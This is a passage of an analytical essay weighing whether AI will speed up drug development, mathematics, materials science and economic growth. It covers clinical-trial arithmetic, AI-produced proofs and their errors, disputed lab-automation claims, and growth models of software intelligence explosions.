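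The total is 13.5 years. Suppose AI makes the first three stages ten times as fast, which is generous because they include a lot of laboratory work. Those stages shrink from 4.5 years to less than half a year, but the total falls only to about 9.5 years. Even if they took no time, the total would still be nine years.

Fewer failures could shorten the wait for a new drug, even though a successful drug would still need the same time to pass through the stages. About 12 per cent of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market, so each success takes between eight and nine candidates on average. If better predictions doubled the success rate in phase 2, each success would take just over four. If researchers had several candidates for a disease but could afford to test only one at a time, this would cut the expected wait from the first trial to an approved drug from about 30 years to about 18,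 based on the figures in the table.

With enough money and patients, researchers could instead test 20 candidates at once. At today's success rates, the chance that at least one reaches the market within eight years would be about 92 per cent, provided the candidates fail independently. But failures are often correlated. If all 20 candidates rest on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will probably all fail, and AI systems that reason in similar ways could make such shared mistakes more common.

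Amodei's claim, however, is about the amount of progress in a period, not the speed of a single project. The next table assumes that AI immediately increases the number of drug programmes started each year tenfold, with unchanged success rates. The last column shows how many years' worth of programmes, at today's rate, would start and finish within a decade.

| Change | Years per drug | Years' worth completed in a decade |
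|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many programmes, nothing faster | 13.5 | 0 |
| First three stages also ten times as fast | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Trials and review also take half as long | 5.5 | 45 |
| Phases 2 and 3 also run at the same time | 4.2 | 58 |
| Amodei's hope of about one year per drug | 1 | 90 |

Faster discovery alone would produce far less than 50 years of progress. Halving the length of trials and review without faster discovery would do no better, producing about five years' worth. Both changes together would produce most of the 50 years. On these assumptions, the claim is reasonable for medicine only if clinical trials change a great deal. Trials would also need up to ten times as many patients, or five times as many if the success rate in phase 2 doubled.

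Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs varies roughly with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. That shortens recruitment, but it doesn't always shorten the follow-up. If a drug is meant to keep people alive for five years, the trial has to last long enough to show that it does, unless an earlier sign, such as a blood test result, reliably predicts survival.

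Amodei also points out that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took only nine months to approve, and thinks two months would have been enough. But these vaccines had unusual advantages, because the virus was spreading so fast that a difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people soon appeared, and governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in. A drug against ageing, one of his own examples, would be harder to test quickly, since ageing is slow and there is no agreed early measure of whether such a drug works.

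### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Most of these limits don't apply to mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at between $100 and $1,000 per result.

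OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 of them, a success rate of 9 per cent even if every result is right. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each solved problem cost about eleven times the quoted sum, which is still cheap compared with months of a mathematician's salary.

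About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. For the rest, readers initially had only the model's text and OpenAI's checks. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one of them. The other two used a construction from the faulty paper. OpenAI also revised 14 more. An error in one paper could undermine others elsewhere in the collection too, because some of its most important results rely on results that nobody had confirmed. One example is a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions.

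Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

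A proof written in Lean can be checked very quickly. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the files compiled, that they proved exactly the accepted formal statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written programs accepted the proof.

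Comparing the statements matters because Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came with Lean code, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result probably stands, but people who study the paper to learn the method may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

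Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking it. Five physicists spent about two weeks assessing OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations behind much of particle physics, is mathematically consistent. They accepted it after confirming that the Lean code matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider awarding its million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis only after a proof has been published, mathematicians have generally accepted it and at least two years have passed, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

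The Yang–Mills proof is also rare evidence about the returns to cognitive labour. It builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that Balaban's programme faced no obvious obstacles, only great complexity, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem stayed open for decades because too few people could work on it. Witten guesses that the second half of the Yang–Mills problem, where no such groundwork exists, is still "pretty far off". So even where no experiments are needed, extra thinking may speed up progress much more on some problems than on others.

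A few of the new theorems could feed back into AI. On 24 November, OpenAI published a claimed proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication, the main operation in training AI models, is exactly 2.25. Doubling the size of two square matrices makes multiplying them eight times as much work with the schoolbook method, but less than five times as much with an exponent of 2.25. However, the exponent only describes how the work grows for extremely large matrices. Mathematicians have known for decades of methods with better exponents than the ones computers use, but those methods are slower at any practical size. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that the benefit will depend on how well the new method runs on real hardware.

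### Proteins and crystals

A prediction about a protein or a crystal needs a laboratory to confirm it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding that shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold's creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

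AlphaFold is strong evidence that AI can replace some experiments, but it was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over five decades and stored in a public database. Few other questions in biology have such a large and consistent record. For most questions, a developer would first have to pay for experiments to produce the data, which is the missing-data limit in Amodei's list.

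In materials science, predictions can easily outpace tests. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, used a Google DeepMind system called GNoME to predict 2.2 million crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked the most stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, examined a sample for *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds. A list of candidates is still helpful if it points chemists towards good ones, but its length is a poor measure of progress.

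An automated laboratory can test such predictions without waiting for people. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab at Berkeley, where robots mixed and heated powders while software chose the recipes and interpreted the X-ray measurements. The paper reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work.

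In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They thought it had probably made known compounds in about two thirds of the claimed successes. The predicted structures had different metal atoms in a regular pattern, while the known versions have them mixed at random, and the software had trouble telling the two apart.

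The robots did make dozens of samples with little help, and the dispute is mostly about how the results were interpreted. Automating the lab work may therefore not remove the experimental bottleneck. If a laboratory makes samples ten times as fast but misidentifies many of them, specialists have to recheck the results, and their time becomes the new bottleneck. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts took much less work to find and fix.

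### From the laboratory to patients

Rentosertib is one of the most advanced tests of AI in medicine. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for safety testing. The first three stages in the table above take 4.5 years, so this was about three times as fast, although one selected success can't show what AI achieves on average.

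Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the phase 2a trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the lowest daily dose as with the placebo, and somewhat more common in the other two groups. The more striking result was that the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 who took the highest daily dose all at once, while it fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo.

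The difference is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the two confidence intervals overlap (a rise of 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug, and a fall of 116 to a rise of 76 for the placebo). Pamrevlumab, another drug for the same disease, also slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 48-week phase 2 trial of 103 patients, then failed in phase 3 in 2023. Rentosertib's early history supports the claim that AI can shorten discovery, but it is not yet evidence that AI-designed drugs fail less often, which would matter more.

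AI could also speed up experiments by helping the people who carry them out. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of virology tasks. One group could use AI chatbots and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the other group.

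The trial had too few successes in either group to detect a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though chance could explain the gap. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes both a moderate handicap and a very large benefit.

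The result is weak evidence about how much chatbots would help experts. Novices struggle with manual technique, which is hard to learn from text, and often can't tell whether a chatbot's advice is good. An experienced biologist already has the technique and might gain far more from help choosing an experiment or working out why one failed. Experts could also gain less than novices, because they already know most of what a chatbot would tell a beginner. Settling the question would require a trial with experts working on their own problems. The models in the trial also date from mid-2025, and later ones may be considerably better at helping with laboratory work.

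### More papers and fewer topics

Even if AI helps individual scientists, science as a whole may not benefit to the same extent. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41 million natural science papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 per cent narrower, and scientists who later cited the same AI-assisted paper engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less.

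These comparisons are between scientists who chose to use AI and scientists who didn't. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may adopt new tools first and would have published more anyway, so the threefold difference doesn't measure how much AI adds. The narrowing is easier to explain as an effect of AI, because AI works best where data is already plentiful, and scientists who follow the data will tend to gather in the same areas. Most of the papers also predate today's AI agents, so the pattern could change if agents make it easy to collect data on neglected questions.

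Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that producing papers is not the bottleneck in scientific progress. The number of papers has grown enormously over the past century, while most attempts to measure real progress show it flat or slowing. The bottleneck may instead be the attention that scientists can give to new ideas, or careers that reward safe and frequent publication. More papers would then make matters worse, as adding lanes does on a road that leads to a slow toll booth.

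They also worry about errors and about prediction without understanding. In an earlier review, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they found one common mistake in 294 papers across 17 fields. Researchers had let information from the test data into the training data, which made their models look more accurate than they were. Accurate predictions can also lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth could always improve their predictions by adding more circles to their model, and AI would have helped them do this faster.

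OpenAI's manuscripts provide some support for the argument about attention. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. According to a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that one result, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Kim could still use the theorem, which counts against the view that results nobody understands are worthless.

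Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI could slow science needs more evidence. Progress may instead have stayed flat while the number of papers grew because research gets harder, as Bloom and colleagues found in fields from chips to crops. If that is the main cause, science needs more research labour. The claim is most convincing where results are hard to check and careers depend on publishing them. It applies less to a company that is trying to make a battery and can measure whether it works.

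This debate lacks direct evidence, and one study that seemed to provide it should not be used. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, released in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, described an AI tool being randomly introduced among 1,018 scientists at a large company. It reported that the tool led to 44 per cent more new materials and 39 per cent more patent applications. Leading economists praised the paper and newspapers covered it widely. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion.

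If the data can't be trusted, nothing calculated from them is evidence in either direction, including the 44 per cent figure and the paper's finding that the best scientists gained most. Articles and forecasts from before May 2025 may rely on the paper without naming it, so any similar figure for materials research needs to be traced to its source.

### Robots, simulations and quicker trials

People who expect a large acceleration reply that none of the experimental limits is fixed. Researchers can build better instruments, replace some experiments with simulations and let robots do the rest. Amodei gives the example of reading a genome, the cost of which has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades, making new kinds of research possible.

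Robots can already run long experimental searches. *A mobile robotic chemist*, by Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020), describes a robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory at Liverpool and carried out 688 experiments in eight days. It found a chemical mixture six times as good at using light to produce hydrogen from water as the mixtures it started from. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed 36,000 different reactions for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost by 40 per cent compared with the previous best method.

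Both searches used quick reactions and had a single number to improve, like the contest to train NanoGPT faster. The companies also demonstrated the saving on only one protein, and people still had to prepare the materials. The searches show that robots can greatly increase the number of short experiments, but robots don't shorten slow ones. A thousand robots can test a thousand drugs on cells in a week, but a mouse study of ageing would still take a large part of a mouse's life.

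Simulation could avoid such delays more directly, by replacing the slow experiment. It works well where scientists know the underlying equations or have enough data to do without them, as with protein shapes, but they have neither for a whole human body. AI can learn to predict from cell experiments which drugs are toxic, but checking those predictions requires results from patients, which a company gets only as fast as its trials finish. Simulations of the body will therefore probably improve gradually and be least reliable for drugs that work in a completely new way.

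Changes to clinical trials could bring larger gains sooner, and most of these changes don't depend on AI. In March 2020, researchers in British hospitals began the RECOVERY trial, which compared several COVID-19 treatments at once with very simple paperwork. By mid-June, a comparison involving roughly 6,400 people had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial was fast because hospitals were full of patients, the outcome was survival after 28 days, and doctors had already used the drug for decades.

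Outcomes take longer to appear in many chronic diseases, but hospitals could still use the simple design and shared comparison group to study many illnesses. In the drug-development example, making discovery ten times faster made little difference unless trials and review also took half as long. Whether AI brings decades of medical progress within one decade may therefore depend as much on how quickly hospitals and regulators can test and review new drugs as on how capable AI becomes.

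## Would faster research raise growth across the economy?

A better algorithm or a new drug adds to economic growth only when people use it to produce something. Economists usually look for the effect in total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces with given quantities of labour and capital. AI could raise TFP by speeding up research in other fields that leads to better technology, or by doing ordinary work itself. Either way, the gain depends heavily on the tasks that AI doesn't improve.

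### How slow tasks come to dominate

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who either make goods or care for people, and everyone wants one unit of care with each unit of goods. If each worker can produce one unit of either, 50 people do each job and the economy produces 50 units of each. Then automation makes goods workers ten times as productive. Nine workers make all the goods, the other 91 provide care, and output rises to about 91 units of each. After another tenfold gain, one worker makes all the goods, but output rises by only 9 per cent. Goods production is a hundred times as efficient as at the start, yet the economy produces only about twice as much, and nearly all its spending goes on care.

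The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called "cost disease", in 1967. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies it to AI. In the paper's model, output comes from many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth can stay steady even as the automated share approaches 100 per cent. In one simulation, labour still earns about two thirds of all income at that point, because what machines make has become so cheap. The model could explain why two centuries of automation haven't caused explosive growth.

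Aghion and colleagues find that automating some research tasks and then stopping brings only a one-time gain, while automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year raises growth permanently. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, growth becomes explosive (income reaches infinity in finite time) only if AI takes over every research task.

Partial automation can be enough for growth to explode if the elasticity is exactly one. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and growth explodes if a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5 per cent. But the example sets β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at only 0.5. With β at 3, a value based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole economy, the same improvement would have to raise output by more than 3 per cent, which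 is hardly plausible.

### Estimates of the weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". They ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

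(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows the results of this formula for software, which is about 2 per cent of US GDP, and for all the thinking work a person could do remotely on a computer, which is estimated at about a third.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive tasks | just under 20% | 50% | about 240% |

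Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, so even unlimited thinking would raise output by less than a fifth. But the formula keeps workers in their old jobs, whereas in the example of goods and care, the entire gain came from workers moving. If everyone whose thinking work AI took over could do the remaining jobs equally well, those jobs would have twice as much labour, and output would rise by nearly half with the same elasticity.

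The value of 0.3 comes mainly from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. The history of computers also suggests a low value. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent recently. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

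In Jones and Tonetti's account, machines improve much faster than people, so an economy grows by moving tasks from people to machines. They estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87 per cent of their TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. This figure depends on how many tasks businesses automated in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate. They call this a "heroic measurement". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

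They then simulate the future with a feedback loop, in which automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than at today's growth rate. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

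*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about the paper, says weak links explain much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), another reply, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because it expects automation to come sooner than in any of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. Both sides could accept the same formula and still disagree about when the last weak links will disappear. Growth figures alone may not settle that disagreement for decades, because in the slower simulation an economy that eventually automates everything looks the same for 75 years as one where 3 per cent of tasks are never automated.

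### Research fields that help one another

The simulations by Jones and Tonetti have a single stock of ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another. Better software lets a chip run more AI workers, and better chips provide more computing power for the same money. The additional AI workers can then improve both software and chips. In a further economic loop, AI workers raise output, and some of the extra income pays for more research and chips. Growth explodes if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

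A simplified model has two research sectors, software and chips. Suppose that 1 per cent more AI workers eventually improve software by 0.5 per cent and chips by 0.4 per cent, and that each improvement lets the same budget pay for proportionally more AI workers. The software loop alone would double any initial gain and then fade. With both loops, each 1 per cent gain leads to a further 0.9 per cent, so the initial gain grows tenfold before the process fades. Now suppose the extra workers also raise output enough to increase the budget for AI by 0.2 per cent. Each 1 per cent gain then leads to another 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates, although none of the three loops could sustain itself alone.

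In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that growth becomes explosive if AI takes over only 13 per cent of the tasks people do in every sector. At 8 per cent, the long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services.

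Chip research matters so much because its returns have been exceptionally high. In the two-sector example, the strength of each research loop is the return to research, r, multiplied by the share of research tasks that AI does. The history of transistor density implies an r of about five, so automating 13 per cent of chip research would give its loop a strength of 0.65, almost two thirds of the threshold.

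### Testing the six-year result

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity, with infinite output, within six years. In the column, they describe this as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

The two-sector example shows how much such a result depends on r for software. With software research fully automated, the strength of the software loop equals r. If r is 1.2, software research accelerates by itself. If r is 0.8, automating 5 per cent of chip research adds about 0.25, which takes the total just over one. If r is 0.5, the total is 0.75, and the economic loop adds too little to raise it to one when AI does 5 per cent of ordinary work. All three values are within Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 for research on fixed hardware.

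The contribution from chips is uncertain too. Transistors can't keep shrinking for ever, and if r for chip research fell from five to one, automating 5 per cent of it would add only 0.05. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that an economy that just passes the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity.

A more serious problem is that their basic model uses an elasticity of substitution of one between human and AI tasks, so it has no weak links. Past automation is evidence against this assumption. In such a model, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital rises in step with automation. According to Jones and Tonetti, the automated share of tasks in American business rose from about 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, but capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent. The task shares are rough, but they would have to be very wrong to fit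 an elasticity of one.

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks are important but argue that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, because each newly automated task removes a weak link. That is reasonable, but it makes the 13 per cent threshold much less meaningful. If tasks are poor substitutes, automating 13 per cent of them and then stopping would not be enough, and the outcome would depend on how quickly automation spreads to the rest. One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.

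### Chips, factories and robots

The chip-design loop has the best record, but it is much slower than the software loop. Developers can start using a better algorithm within days or weeks, whereas chips based on a new design take months to manufacture, and companies then have to buy them. This delay matters less while computing capacity is growing quickly. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the world's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, which would mean that about half of it at any time is less than seven months old. If capacity grew more slowly, a better design would take much longer to spread.

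Making more chips, rather than better ones, takes longer still. A company that wants to double its output may need new factories, which take years to build and need specialised machines, pure chemicals and reliable electricity. AI can help plan all this, but robots or people have to do the physical work.

With Burtsev's reproduction number at 1.2, a small lead grows by only about 6 per cent a year if each round of the loop takes three years. A loop through factories can therefore sustain itself and still have little effect for a decade. This is another reason to doubt the six-year result if software research can't pass the threshold without progress in chips.

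Robots could raise growth even if research didn't speed up. Today, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because somebody has to operate them. If machines could do every task, including building and repairing other machines, the gains would stop shrinking. Aghion and colleagues show that growth would then depend on how much the economy invests and how productive its machines are.

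For example, suppose the economy invests a fifth of its output, 5 per cent of its machines wear out each year, and every $100 of machinery produces $40 of output a year. New machines then add 8 per cent to the stock each year and wear removes 5 per cent, so the economy grows by 3 per cent a year without any new technology. If better technology doubled what each machine produces, growth would rise to 11 per cent, and another doubling would raise it to 27 per cent. Steady progress in technology would therefore be enough to make growth accelerate. But this holds only if machines do every job, from mining copper to fixing a broken pipe. If a few jobs still needed people, those jobs would again be weak links.

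### Narrow skills and broad ones

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI could gain narrow capabilities without gaining many broad ones. Software engineering is mostly a narrow capability, and by Jones and Tonetti's formula, even infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only a few per cent. Looking after a confused patient or rewiring an old building requires broad capabilities, which do little to improve algorithms.

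An acceleration confined to narrow capabilities might barely show up in economic statistics and still do harm, because breaking one essential link takes much less skill than improving them all. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research will never be the main source of AI's economic value. According to official US figures, labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, and research by private firms accounted for only 0.2 percentage points of that. They estimate that public research added about as much, which brings the total to 0.4 points, or roughly 20 per cent of the growth. About half of the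 growth came from giving workers more capital, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

The 20 per cent figure is probably too low, because companies bought some of that capital only after research had made it worth buying. In a standard growth model where 35 per cent of income goes to capital, a technological gain of 0.4 points raises labour productivity by about 0.6 points once investment has caught up. Research would then explain about a third of the growth.

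Erdil and Barnett also point out that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times the effect of 1 per cent more research. They conclude that automating all work would be worth far more than automating research alone.

Suppose there are enough AI workers to add 1 per cent to the country's labour. In ordinary jobs, they would raise output by about 0.6 per cent. In research, they would increase research labour by 20 per cent, which, on Erdil and Barnett's figures, would eventually raise output by about 2.4 per cent if laboratories and equipment grew in proportion. Research would therefore be the better use for society while AI workers are scarce. Companies may still prefer ordinary jobs because, as Erdil and Barnett point out, most of the benefit of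 research goes to people other than those who pay for it.

They also doubt that AI could take over research before other work. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require just abstract reasoning. Of the five most important tasks, only one did. The others involve physical work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. By the time AI could do all that, they argue, it would already have taken over many more routine jobs.

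This argument is convincing for medicine, but much less so for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI research was one of the first fields to speed up noticeably, although people still direct the work. Erdil and Barnett argue separately that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably stop the software loop early. They still think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as today, or faster.

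### Low forecasts and what companies report

Jones and Tonetti cite one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect, a 2024 forecast by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. Acemoglu estimated that companies could profitably hand AI a little under 5 per cent of work, measured by its value, and that doing so would cut the cost of that work by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade.

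Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's numbers and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his annual figure. The gap shows how sensitive such forecasts are to the share of work that AI can do and the savings it brings. Acemoglu counts only savings on existing tasks and leaves out faster research. That is a reasonable simplification if new discoveries take more than ten years to affect the economy, but it means we can learn very little about the feedback loop from his estimate.

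Companies report small effects so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from February 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent saw no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That is a little under 0.5 per cent a year, well above Acemoglu's forecast and below Aghion and Bunel's, though the survey didn't measure TFP.

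These answers count against the idea that AI had already transformed ordinary business by early 2026. They are weaker evidence about the future, because many firms had only begun to use AI and the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Executives may also be poor judges of its effect, as the software developers in METR's trial were. Since AI companies are a tiny fraction of all firms, the survey results would have been much the same even if research inside those companies had already been accelerating.

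## How fast and how far could an acceleration go?

Even if research passes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, the resulting gains could be modest or enormous. Their size depends on how much progress speeds up when AI takes over the research, how long it keeps accelerating, and how much better software can get before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate each of these for research done with a fixed number of chips.

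### From full automation to the ceiling

Their simulation begins when AI systems take over all the research at an AI company, providing 900 times as much thinking as its human researchers did. Software progress immediately becomes several times faster. After that, the time each doubling of software takes depends on the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the return to research. In this model it already accounts for the fixed supply of chips, so the threshold is one. The exponent p measures crowding. With p at 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.23. The model also includes a ceiling on software, and r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the ceiling.

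Davidson and Houlden count an improvement as one doubling of software if it is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers. They estimate that software has recently doubled every three months and has contributed half of all AI progress, with computing power contributing the rest. A normal year of AI progress is therefore worth eight doublings of software, with four coming from software itself and the equivalent of four from computing power.

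With every input at its middle value, software at first improves eight times as fast as before. The pace rises to almost 11 times the original after about five months, then drops because r has fallen below one. The first year brings 4.4 years' worth of AI progress, and the second adds 1.4.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from ranges they considered plausible. About 60 per cent of the runs produced at least three years of progress in one year, and about 20 per cent produced at least ten. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI systems discover a fundamentally different way to build AI.

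For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Three years of progress is also roughly a thousandfold rise in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). The newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from Hyperdimensional, gives the rule of thumb that each tenfold rise in computing power cuts a model's error rate by a factor of ten, taking its reliability from 90 per cent to 99, then to 99.9. By that rule, three years of progress would take a model from 90 to 99.99 per cent. Someone asking single questions might barely notice, but the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake would rise from almost nothing to 99 per cent. Real capabilities don't follow the rule this neatly, but the example shows why the same acceleration could look small to the public and very large to a company that runs long projects with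 AI.

### Which input matters most

The table shows what the formula gives when one input at a time moves to the end of its range and the others stay at their middle values. With all four inputs at their middle values, the formula gives 4.4 years of progress in the first year.

| Input | Range | Middle value | Progress in first year, low end | Progress in first year, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
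| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Return to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 years of progress | 11 years | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
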